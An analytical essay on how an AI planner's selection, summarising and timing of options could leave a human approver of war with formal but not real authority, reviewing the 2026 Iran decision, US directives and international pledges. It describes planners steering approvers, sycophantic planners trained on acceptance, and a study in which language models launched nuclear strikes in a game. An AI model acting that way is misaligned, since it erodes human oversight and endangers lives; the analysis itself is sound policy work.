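# How an AI planner's option framing can hollow out human authorization of force

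## Who authorizes the start of hostilities, and what an AI planner prepares

An AI planner turns goals and intelligence into proposed military actions for a human to approve. It is a kind of decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends actions but does not carry them out. Armed forces already use such software to find and rank targets in ongoing wars. But states reserve the resort to force, meaning the decision to begin hostilities, for a human approver: a president, a cabinet, a parliament or, in narrow circumstances, a commander on the spot.

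An approver with a day or two to decide about war cannot work out every possible response or read the raw intelligence. Somebody else has to pick the options, condense the reports and set the deadline for choosing. Option framing means selecting, describing, ranking and timing the options put to the approver. If a single AI planner does all of that, the approver may keep the legal right to refuse but lose most of the means of using it.

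### Who decides, and what they must judge

D'Alessandra (2026) explains in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* that the UN Charter prohibits a state from threatening or using force against another (Article 2(4)) unless the Security Council authorizes it (Article 42) or the force is a necessary and proportionate act of self-defence against an armed attack (Article 51). A state that claims self-defence bears the burden of justifying its actions to the Security Council. Lawyers dispute whether a state may strike before it is attacked. Those who accept such strikes require more than a real and persistent threat. They require imminence, the legal and factual claim that an attack is so close that the state would lose its chance to defend itself by waiting.

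Thinkers in the just war tradition, a centuries-old body of ethical argument about war, add further conditions. The war must have a just cause, which since 1945 has mostly meant defence against aggression. Force must be a last resort, meaning that no less harmful means would achieve the aim. The war's overall harm must not outweigh the good it is meant to achieve (proportionality), and it must have a reasonable chance of success.

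An approver needs more than a single fact to judge last resort, proportionality or imminence. Judging last resort means comparing courses of action, the military term for worked-out options, and someone who has seen only strike plans cannot make that comparison. Judging proportionality means forecasting what each course of action would lead to. Imminence depends on what the adversary is doing and how much time remains, and the approver usually learns both secondhand.

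Domestic law determines who may authorize the start of hostilities. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president may send forces into hostilities only with a declaration of war, a specific statute or an emergency created by an attack on US territory or forces, and must stop after sixty days unless Congress agrees to continue. Government lawyers under both parties have nevertheless interpreted the president's own powers broadly, to cover force that serves the national interest and falls short of "war in the constitutional sense". D'Alessandra notes that Donald Trump began the war against Iran on 28 February 2026 without authorization from Congress, and that both chambers then narrowly rejected attempts to curb it. Other democracies have different rules. A German government needs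 the Bundestag's consent before it sends troops into armed operations abroad. A British prime minister can order force under the royal prerogative and seeks a Commons vote only by convention.

Commanders in the field can also start hostilities. Under the standing US rules of engagement, a unit commander may use force in response to a hostile act, or a demonstrated intent to commit one, without asking Washington. The commander may have only seconds to decide, and an exchange of fire between two ships can grow into a war that no legislature has discussed.

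### From intelligence report to signature

The decision to attack Iran is a good example because reporters have reconstructed it meeting by meeting, and because people did everything that an AI planner might do. The fullest account is The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), which reprints New York Times reporting based on interviews with unnamed sources.

On 11 February, in the White House Situation Room, Israeli prime minister Binyamin Netanyahu presented the case for a joint war against Iran. His team predicted that Iran's missile programme would be gone within weeks, that the regime would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, and that an uprising could follow. "Sounds good to me," Trump said. Overnight, US analysts split the pitch into four claims. They judged that the United States could kill Iran's supreme leader and could cripple the country's power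 to threaten its neighbours. They considered the other two claims, a popular uprising and a new secular government, detached from reality. Trump heard this the next day and concluded that his decision did not depend on the last two.

The discussion then turned to options and risks. General Dan Caine, chair of the joint chiefs of staff, explained how a campaign would affect US munitions stocks and how hard it would be to secure the strait, but declined to recommend for or against it. JD Vance, the vice-president, preferred no strikes, or limited ones if strikes went ahead. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, preferred to keep up the pressure without a full-scale war. Trump's negotiators thought they could probably get some kind of deal in months. Separately, ABC News' *Trump considering initial limited strike against Iran, source says* (2026) described options ranging from a limited strike,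 meant to improve the US negotiating position, to larger attacks on government, military and nuclear sites. Trump had given Iran 10 days, or 15 at most, to reach a deal.

The timetable then shortened because new intelligence indicated that the supreme leader and other top officials would soon meet above ground, in daylight. At the final meeting, on 26 February, the White House counsel said the attack was legally permissible, given how officials had conceived the plan and presented it to the president. Caine told Trump he had until 4pm the next day to give the order, and Trump sent it at 3:38pm.

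The deadline, then, came from an opportunity to hit a target, which is different from an imminent threat. *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) describes a letter of 10 March to the Security Council in which the United States called the attacks "necessary and proportionate" self-defence. A critic in the online law journal Just Security replied that the government had shown no armed attack by Iran on Israel or the United States. According to The Nightly's *All the President’s men*, the case Trump and his aides made also included false claims about how imminent the threat was.

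An AI planner could enter this sequence at three places:

- **Options.** It could write the option set, the courses of action that reach the approver out of all those that were possible. In February this was the work of Caine and the defence secretary, with Vance, Rubio and the negotiators pulling in other directions.
- **Summaries.** It could condense the intelligence and attach probabilities to it, as the analysts did overnight.
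- **Deadline.** It could estimate when the chance to act would lapse, and so when the approver had to answer.

In February, different people did these three jobs. When Netanyahu oversold his case, people with their own sources could tell the president so within a day. An approver who depends on one planner for all three jobs has no one with independent sources to correct the planner's account, unless the government has deliberately appointed someone to do that.

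No AI system appears in the New York Times account of the decision. The AI that reporters have described in the Iran war was used for targeting. Lyngaas (2026), citing several sources in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reported that Anthropic's model Claude, among other tools, sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of a software platform called the Maven Smart System. The former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that these systems do not address whether a faster pace of strikes brings strategic success. They also do not settle whether to go to war.

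Targeting illustrates how the three jobs can run together. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an imagined case in which a system combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list with confidence levels, then generates strike options for the target an analyst picks. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for new options using only the aircraft and weapons already on station, and the revised plan has a larger blast radius. A human still authorizes the strike, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Applying this to the start of a war means reasoning by analogy, since a head of government has rival advisers and usually has days to decide, while a targeting cell may have minutes.

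### Decision support and automated self-defence

In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish two ways AI could enter the resort to force. The first is automated self-defence, where a system both works out a response and carries it out. Two autonomous underwater vehicles might escalate an encounter that neither government wanted, or a network might answer a cyberattack on its own. In a scenario they cite from the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, part of the problem is that an autonomous vehicle cannot recognize a warning shot. The second is decision support, where systems supply predictions or recommendations and humans remain "the final arbiters". An AI planner is a form of decision support, so the debate over rules for autonomous weapons largely doesn't cover it.

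Erskine and Miller admit that their forecast of AI in the war room is speculative. They base it on the spread of AI systems in courts, medicine and aviation, states' fear of falling behind, and AI companies' contracts with defence agencies. They also think rival agencies would probably each run their own systems, which could leave a leader with several competing machine assessments. A single planner that controls everything the approver sees is therefore the worst case and may not be typical, though officials could come close to it by merging several systems' outputs into one recommendation.

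### Formal and real authority

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. His claim concerns who holds the right to decide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call this right formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A person with formal authority loses real authority to an adviser who knows much more.

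Their model has a principal, who here stands for the approver, and an agent, who stands for the planner. Several projects are possible, and at first all of them look alike. The principal learns what each is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*; both can raise their chances by spending more effort. The agent then reports as much or as little of what he has learned as he likes, and the principal chooses. If she is informed she takes her favourite project, worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his favourite, because a blind pick of her own could turn out worse. His favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α*, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how well their interests agree. With *g*(*E*) as the cost of her own inquiries, her expected payoff is

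*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the approver has a 20% chance of being informed, the planner has a 90% chance, and *α* is 0.5. The planner's choice then prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, the approver's own choice prevails in 20%, and nothing happens in the remaining 8%. The approver's payoff before costs is 0.56*B*. If a tight deadline cuts the approver's chance of being informed to 5%, the planner's share rises to about 86% and the approver's payoff falls to 0.48*B*, even though the approver still has the right to decide.

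Aghion and Tirole identify urgency and overload as two conditions that shift real authority down to subordinates. Their example is outside examiners of a doctoral thesis who wait for the finished document before getting involved and by then can usually do little except pass it. They also show that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the principal's benefits from withholding information that would make it easier for the principal to investigate.

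This theory is about firms and bureaucracies, and it fits war imperfectly. The agent in the model is a person who pursues career benefits and needs motivating. The result also holds for an AI planner without such motives, provided its ranking of the options consistently differs from the approver's. A more serious mismatch is that in the basic model even the agent's favourite project leaves the principal no worse off than doing nothing, whereas a needless war is far worse than doing nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a similar case, in which one of the serious projects is harmful. An uninformed principal can then refuse to sign until the agent has disclosed enough to rule that project out, provided she can verify what he discloses. So an approver who lacks information about a war plan has good reason to withhold approval until the planner discloses more, if there is time and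 the planner's claims can be checked.

As a working test, an approval is substantive if the approver could have learned of an acceptable alternative, checked the main factual claim, and refused in time. The first condition addresses the agent's freedom to report only some of the projects. The second distinguishes a claim the approver can verify from one that amounts to a suggestion. Both are worthless without enough time, which already looks short in targeting. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI-driven targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

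The words "could have" make the test easy to pass. An approver who could have checked a claim passes even if they didn't check it, for instance because of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking it needs), or if they checked it and chose badly. Trump heard alternatives from his vice-president, had the Israeli claims tested overnight and could have said no until 4pm on the last day, so on the published account his approval passes, even though he kept the treasury and energy secretaries and the director of national intelligence out of the planning group. Another writer in Just Security attributes the failure to the president's decision-making, not to the analysis he received. The test shows whether the approver made the decision or merely signed it, but not whether the war is wise or lawful.

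### An invented crisis

Real decisions involve too many factors for simple arithmetic, so a made-up example is useful. A country's neighbour has moved troops towards their shared border and may be preparing to attack or holding an exercise. Before any new intelligence arrives, the country's leader puts the probability of an attack at 0.3, and will strike first only if it reaches 0.5. An AI planner prepares the options, the intelligence summary and the deadline, but only the leader can authorize a strike.

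A threshold of 0.5 means the leader thinks striking when no attack is coming is as bad as waiting when one is. This is the leader's own rule. International law sets no numerical threshold for imminence, and a lawyer might well want more than even odds.

At a probability of 0.3, the answer is no, because the threshold is 0.5. In odds, these are 3 to 7 and 1 to 1, so reaching the threshold takes new evidence that is 7/3, or about 2.3, times as likely if an attack is coming as if none is. Suppose that satellite images show field hospitals going up near the border, and that armies build them before 70% of real attacks and during 30% of exercises. If the leader believes that one report, it raises the probability to exactly 0.5.

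## What rules on human approval require

In the invented crisis, the leader's decision would satisfy any rule that requires only that a human decide, even if the planner had singled out the report on field hospitals, prepared only strike plans and allowed one hour for an answer. A stricter rule would have to cover the planner itself or specify what the leader must see before signing. Most of the rules governments now cite were written for other purposes: to restrain weapons that might fire on their own, to keep machines away from nuclear launch, or to divide war powers between a president and a legislature.

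### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons dates from 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision kept the original definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

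The central requirement is that designers build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders and operators must themselves take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive*). An autonomous weapon must also pass a review by senior officials before development, unless it is exempt.

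None of this requires a person to approve each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must act before the machine can proceed. The US government has deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible. Its 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons explained that human judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. An AI planner makes those decisions on the approver's behalf, and a commander who adopts them has, on a generous reading, been involved.

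The directive bears on the start of hostilities in one narrow case. Crews may use supervised autonomous weapons to defend their ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and these weapons need no senior review. A ship's defences could therefore fire early shots in a clash between two countries at peace. But the directive does not cover a president who reads a summary and orders an attack by ordinary piloted aircraft.

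Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive omits decision-support systems altogether, including software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or gives commanders ranked courses of action. They think such software has escaped scrutiny because officials presume that a system which only advises leaves human judgment intact. This slightly overstates the omission, because the directive's glossary lists cueing potential targets to operators, prioritizing selected targets and timing when to fire among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. The policy would therefore cover software that ranks targets inside a weapon system, but not a separate program that ranks the same targets for a headquarters. Their main point still holds for an AI planner, which is not part of any weapon.

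Under one proposal, the Pentagon would extend its directive in four ways. The directive would require one named person to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations of lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target at each stage. The systems would have to keep logs and readable traces of their reasoning. Lawyers would review the systems as a "means or method of warfare".

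These proposals suit targeting decisions better than decisions to go to war. Everyone already knows who is accountable when a president starts a war, and careful review of the listed options cannot reveal one that the planner left out. The logs would help most, since an official could trace a claim in a summary to the report behind it, but only if someone had time to look before the signature.

Other Pentagon guidance does cover decision-support systems, though it carries less force. The department's 2020 ethical principles apply to AI in general, and Lyngaas notes that they also rely on "appropriate levels of judgment". A 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, the congressional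 watchdog, checked whether projects followed the tenets by surveying 10 officials, each working on a different AI project. The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Most officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

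Ten answers are too few to generalize to the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The staffing shortfall is harder to dismiss. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of the 10 posts it was authorized to fill. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told reporters that the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction.

### The memorandum of June 2026 and the missing update

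The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, required the defence secretary to issue an updated version of the 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No report of a new version had surfaced by late October. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex. For now, the 2023 directive is the latest version that outsiders can read.

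The memorandum requires the update to promote AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and defines the chain of command as the succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control. This protects formal authority, but the definition does not address who supplies the person at the top with options. Accountability, one of the memorandum's four pillars, covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and commanders answer for those obligations.

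The assurance pillar comes closer. Agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and intelligence and defence officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods. But reliability here means performing "as required", so a planner that never offers a no-force option (a worked-out course of action without armed force) still counts as reliable if nobody has required it to offer one.

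NSPM-11 also cancelled a rule that governed part of the planner's work. It rescinded the Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". The framework that accompanied the 2024 memorandum had barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader. This protection was modest and would not have applied to a summary that a human had lightly edited, but it helped the approver see where the evidence came from. NSPM-11 contains no equivalent requirement.

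People outside the Pentagon have pressed for the update to cover more than weapons. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the department how it would prevent friendly-fire incidents involving autonomous weapons or systems that recommend targets, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough time for analysis. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more limited update of the existing definitions. The CSIS proposal would bring much decision support under the directive. But because it starts from the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to hitting it, it would probably not cover a planner that advises a cabinet on whether to open hostilities.

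### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint doctrine is the US military's official guidance on how its services fight together. Commanders normally follow it but may depart from it when circumstances demand. Bloomberg reporters obtained the unpublished April revision of the targeting doctrine, and The Straits Times published their account as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. In a new chapter on the future, the drafters say that humans now initiate actions, and they envisage a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They also write that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

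If a person only monitored an action instead of having to initiate it, their hesitation or overload would let the action go ahead rather than stop it. The approver would have to object in time, which is much harder for someone who depends on the same system for grounds to object.

The drafters also warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and write that AI-assisted decisions need "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which the doctrine does not provide. An appendix makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, whatever automated tools they use. No other US text on military AI comes as close to addressing the planner's jobs of choosing options and setting deadlines. But a commander can be responsible for timing that a machine proposed, and the passage doesn't require the commander to work out the timing independently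 or find out how the machine arrived at it.

Pentagon officials rejected the suggestion that they are removing people from these decisions. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a fuller version of the Bloomberg report, an official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing present practice and the chapter describes the future. Both concern targeting in a war already under way, so applying the doctrine to the decision to resort to force would be an analogy, although the staff who prepare plans for a president could well adopt habits formed in a targeting cell.

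### Nuclear weapons

Governments' firmest promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The statement was a political commitment that did not define control or include any means of verifying it. A month later, the US defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use.

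Both texts reserve the last steps for humans, requiring that a human make the decision and that humans carry it out. A president who ordered a launch because of an AI planner's warning, choosing from options the planner had written, would comply with both.

In 2022 Britain, France and the United States made a broader pledge to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The US Nuclear Posture Review of that year contained a similar commitment. The word "informing" extends the pledge to early-warning reports, estimates of what an adversary is doing, and arguably the list of options. The American framework of 2024 turned this into a prohibition for government agencies, but NSPM-11 rescinded the framework, including the prohibition, in June 2026. The statute remains, but it mentions only execution.

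Even the broader formula leaves room for option framing. An analyst who reads an AI summary and passes it on satisfies the formula, because the analyst is involved in informing the president. To make the formula meaningful, a government would have to specify what the analyst must do, such as checking the sensor data against a second source. The formula is useful as a model for decisions about conventional war because it requires human control to begin before the decision does.

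### Congress and the War Powers Resolution

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is the only American rule that deals directly with the start of hostilities. Besides setting a sixty-day limit, it requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. If there is no declaration of war, the president must also report to Congress within 48 hours of sending them, stating the circumstances that required it, the legal authority for it, and the expected scope and duration. Congress may then request further information.

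In its 1973 report on the War Powers Resolution, the House committee wrote that consultation means the decision is still pending, the president takes part in person, and members of Congress receive all relevant information. If presidents followed this standard, it would be the best protection against option framing in American law, because members could ask for alternatives before the decision was made. But the standard is in the report, not the statute, and presidents have often treated a phone call shortly before an attack as sufficient.

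Congress's review under the law also starts from the president's account. If an AI planner wrote the intelligence summary, the 48-hour report would probably repeat the planner's version of events, and Congress would use the same evidence that persuaded the president to judge a war that had already begun. The sixty-day clock doesn't give a president more time to decide whether to use force.

Recent defence legislation has mostly dealt with oversight and organization. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defence secretary to give notice of waivers issued under the department's guidance on autonomous weapons. Lawmakers can therefore see when the department sets aside its own review, but only for systems the directive covers. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act may be more useful because it set up a team to develop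 a standard way of assessing AI models, and an assessor could test a planner for the options it tends to leave out.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's proposal for fiscal 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget, career fields and authority over operational testing. The provision, section 917, appears only in the Senate version and may not survive in the final act, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. It largely mirrors a plan that Hegseth approved on 30 September 2026. The section would settle who buys, tests and staffs autonomous forces, but not who approves their use or prepares that approval.

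### The Political Declaration and the UN process

The international instrument that best fits an AI planner is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers all military AI, including decision-support systems. Endorsing states agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses and to ensure that their own defence personnel can audit the methods and data behind their systems. They also agree to train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits and resist automation bias.

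Training and auditable data both affect whether an approver can check a summary. But the declaration is not legally binding and does not require anyone to give the approver more than one course of action. No outside body inspects compliance. An early draft from February 2023 included the pledge on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the final version that November left it out.

In resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to military AI, and asked the secretary-general to report on governments' views. Governments have since continued the discussion informally in Geneva. The resolution is broad enough to include planners, and it confirms that a state can't excuse an unlawful attack by blaming its software, but it sets no procedure for human approval. The UN's better-known effort concerns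 lethal autonomous weapons, which Secretary-General António Guterres wants banned. That ban would not cover a planner that only gives advice.

### The case for relying on existing law

The Pentagon argues that all these gaps matter less than they seem to. Hegseth's assurance to the Senate that humans make the lethal decisions rests on a legal argument. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. This gives specific people a reason to check the tool's output, and rules that spread the blame among programmers, vendors and machines might weaken that incentive.

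Existing law also applies whatever tool a commander uses. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the joint chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and, by extension, on any AI system involved. That standard doesn't need to be amended each time the technology changes. A defender of the Pentagon could add that human staffs have always discarded options and condensed reports before a commander saw them, and that nobody proposed a special directive for those staffs.

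This argument is a good reason to apply the ordinary law to AI, but a weak reason to add no further rules. An inquiry after the event may deter carelessness, but it cannot give a commander information that was missing at the time. What counts as reasonable also changes with common practice, so once every headquarters relies on the same kind of planner, relying on it will almost automatically look reasonable. The comparison with human staff holds only while the approver can turn to other people with their own sources, as Trump could in February 2026.

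Individual responsibility is weaker still for a president. A commander who approves an unlawful strike answers to superiors and perhaps to a court martial, but a president who starts a war has no military superior. The remedies are political and lie with Congress, voters and, abroad, the UN Security Council, where the United States holds a veto.

At a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio. Their warning arose from the use of AI in targeting. The commission is a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives that holds hearings but cannot pass legislation, and the testimony created no new duty.

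The dispute between the government and its AI suppliers has also largely left out this problem. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon partly because the company insisted, as The Straits Times reports, that humans should make the final decision to use force. Hegseth says they already do. Both positions concern the final decision, but an AI planner frames the options before anyone makes it.

The table sets each rule against the planner's three jobs.

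| Rule | What humans must do | Who writes the options | Who writes the summaries | Who sets the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Exercise "appropriate" judgment over certain weapons | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Responsible AI memo (2021) | Oversee, verify and monitor AI projects | No rule | General verification only | No rule |
| Targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Answer for priorities, effects and timing | No rule | Warning against over-reliance | Commander answers for timing, whoever proposed it |
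| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Keep AI within the chain of command | No rule | General testing only | No rule |
| US-China statement (2024) and US nuclear policy statute | Decide on nuclear use and carry it out | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| British, French and US nuclear pledge (2022) | Stay involved in informing and executing decisions | Arguably covered | Human involvement | No rule |
| War Powers Resolution (1973) | Consult Congress, then report within 48 hours | No rule | President must state the circumstances | Limits the fighting, not the time to decide |
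| Political Declaration (2023) | Oversee high-consequence uses, train approvers | No rule | Auditable methods and data | No rule |
| UN resolution 79/239 (2024) | Apply existing international law | No rule | No rule | No rule |

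## Why an AI planner may favour force

A planner can satisfy every rule on human approval and still favour war, because none of those rules governs its objective, the measure it uses to rank courses of action. This preference could arise without anyone asking for it, from an objective that omits some of the losses war causes, a forecast that the adversary will grow stronger, or training that rewards proposals humans accept.

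### What the objective leaves out

Designers have to give a planner an objective, and the easiest measures to use are those military staffs already count: targets destroyed, own losses and the probability of success. Estranged allies, a hostile population or a second war five years later are harder to count. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that decision-support systems may systematically recommend escalation because they optimize for tactical results and give too little weight to strategic and political consequences. They also describe how the people tuning a system can accidentally reward it for picking low-value targets that are easy to confirm. Their examples come from targeting, but the equivalent at the start of a war would be a planner that ranks destroying missile sites above negotiating a freeze because a satellite can confirm the destruction but not the freeze.

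The invented border crisis shows how much an omission can matter. Let *W* be the harm of striking when no attack is coming, *L* the harm of waiting when one is, and *p* the probability of an attack. Striking is the better bet when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*).

The leader thinks the two harms are equal, so the threshold is 0.5. If the planner's objective includes only a third of *W*, because it counts the country's own losses but not dead foreigners, lost allies or the long war that might follow, its threshold falls to 0.25. The leader's starting probability of 0.3 is already above that, so the planner would recommend a strike over the other options before any report of field hospitals arrived, even though every figure it gave the leader could be accurate.

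Omissions can also lead a planner to recommend too little force, as when its objective counts its own side's losses but ignores the fate of an undefended ally. A lean towards force still seems more likely, because strikes generate data within hours, while a war that diplomacy prevented leaves no record. This inference rests on what data is available, so it would need testing on each planner.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested an objective that included little besides winning. Nine language models advised a fictional nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against a rival that could not retaliate. The prompt included their leaders' expectation that they would win, but nothing about civilians or ethics. Each model answered 30 times in each of three situations. The table shows the percentage of English-language runs in which each model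 launched a nuclear strike.

| Model | Losing badly | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 88 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 83 | 100 |

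In the last column the country was going to win anyway, and a launch only removed the remaining uncertainty. Four models launched every time. Touchent designed the game so that launching was always the winning move, so these models were pursuing the objective in the prompt. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what they would do with a fuller objective.

In 13 of Claude Sonnet's 30 runs in the last column, its reasoning included moral terms that were not in the prompt. It launched in only one of those runs, but in 11 of the other 17. Sonnet apparently supplied the missing cost itself in some runs, although the moral terms may not have caused the restraint, because it wrote the reasoning and the choice together. When Touchent gave the same prompt in Japanese, Sonnet never launched in this situation. A government could not rely on a planner to fill in costs that its designers forgot if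 the result depends this much on the language of the prompt.

### Striking before the adversary grows stronger

The leader in the border crisis fears an attack in the coming days. A planner that looks years ahead may find a different reason to strike. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, given that war is destructive and some settlement would usually leave both sides better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise to show restraint once it is stronger, because nothing will then force it to keep the promise. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has the advantage.

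In a simplified example with invented numbers, two states are dividing something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. A war now would settle both years, and each side would lose 20 in the fighting. The declining state would win with probability 0.7, so it expects 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 from war, and the rising state expects 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 130 to 70.

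But suppose that by next year the declining state's chance of winning will have dropped to 0.3. War would then bring it only 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10, so the rising state would not need to offer it more than 10. Even if the rising state gave up the whole 100 this year, the declining state would end up with 110, less than the 120 it expects from attacking now. The split of 130 to 70 fails because the rising state would have to hand over 30 next year, when 10 would be enough to avoid war.

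If the declining state's chance of winning drops only to 0.5, waiting can bring it as much as 130, and a peaceful deal is possible. Below 0.4, the state does better by fighting now. A planner that forecast 0.35 when the correct figure was 0.45 would therefore recommend a war that it would have rejected with a better forecast. Long-range forecasts of military power are seldom precise enough to distinguish between those two figures.

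Human leaders also fear rising rivals, and the case for attacking follows from the numbers above, but it treats the shift in power and its danger as fixed. Inspections, an outside guarantee or stronger defences could slow the shift or make it less dangerous. A planner that only compares dates of attack will not generate those no-force options. AI might even reduce the pressure to strike early. In a brief included in Erskine's report *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Benjamin Zala suggests that better pattern recognition could make a state more confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike.

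A gradual shift in power would also fail the legal test of imminence, but a planner whose objective includes no legal constraint could still rank an early attack first.

### Training on acceptance

Developers train many language models partly to give answers that people rate highly. They could train a planner in a similar way, rewarding proposals that officers and officials accept. Acceptance is a fair sign of quality, since experienced people reject bad plans. But people also accept plans because they confirm what those people already think or are worded confidently, so training on acceptance rewards these traits too. If approvers accept 80% of confidently worded plans and 60% of better plans that state their uncertainties, the training will favour the confident ones.

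Training a planner on approvers' reactions makes it favour force only if the approvers already do. A planner trained by leaders who dread war would learn to play down threats. Either way, approvers lose a check on their own inclinations. If a planner had made Netanyahu's pitch for the Iran war and its developers had trained it on Trump's first response, they would have rewarded all its claims, including the two that analysts rejected overnight.

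The evidence for this in military systems is thin. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that decision-support systems may fail by telling operators what they want to hear, for instance by understating collateral damage when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. They say experimenters have observed this type of failure in advanced models, but they report no case from a military system in use. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) cites a proposal that military AI should adapt to each decision-maker's objectives, preferences and track record, including their susceptibility to bias. This could help correct the bias, but the same information would also help a system predict what that person will approve.

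### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers began testing language models in wargames before governments were known to use them for war planning. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found that most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive and that their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

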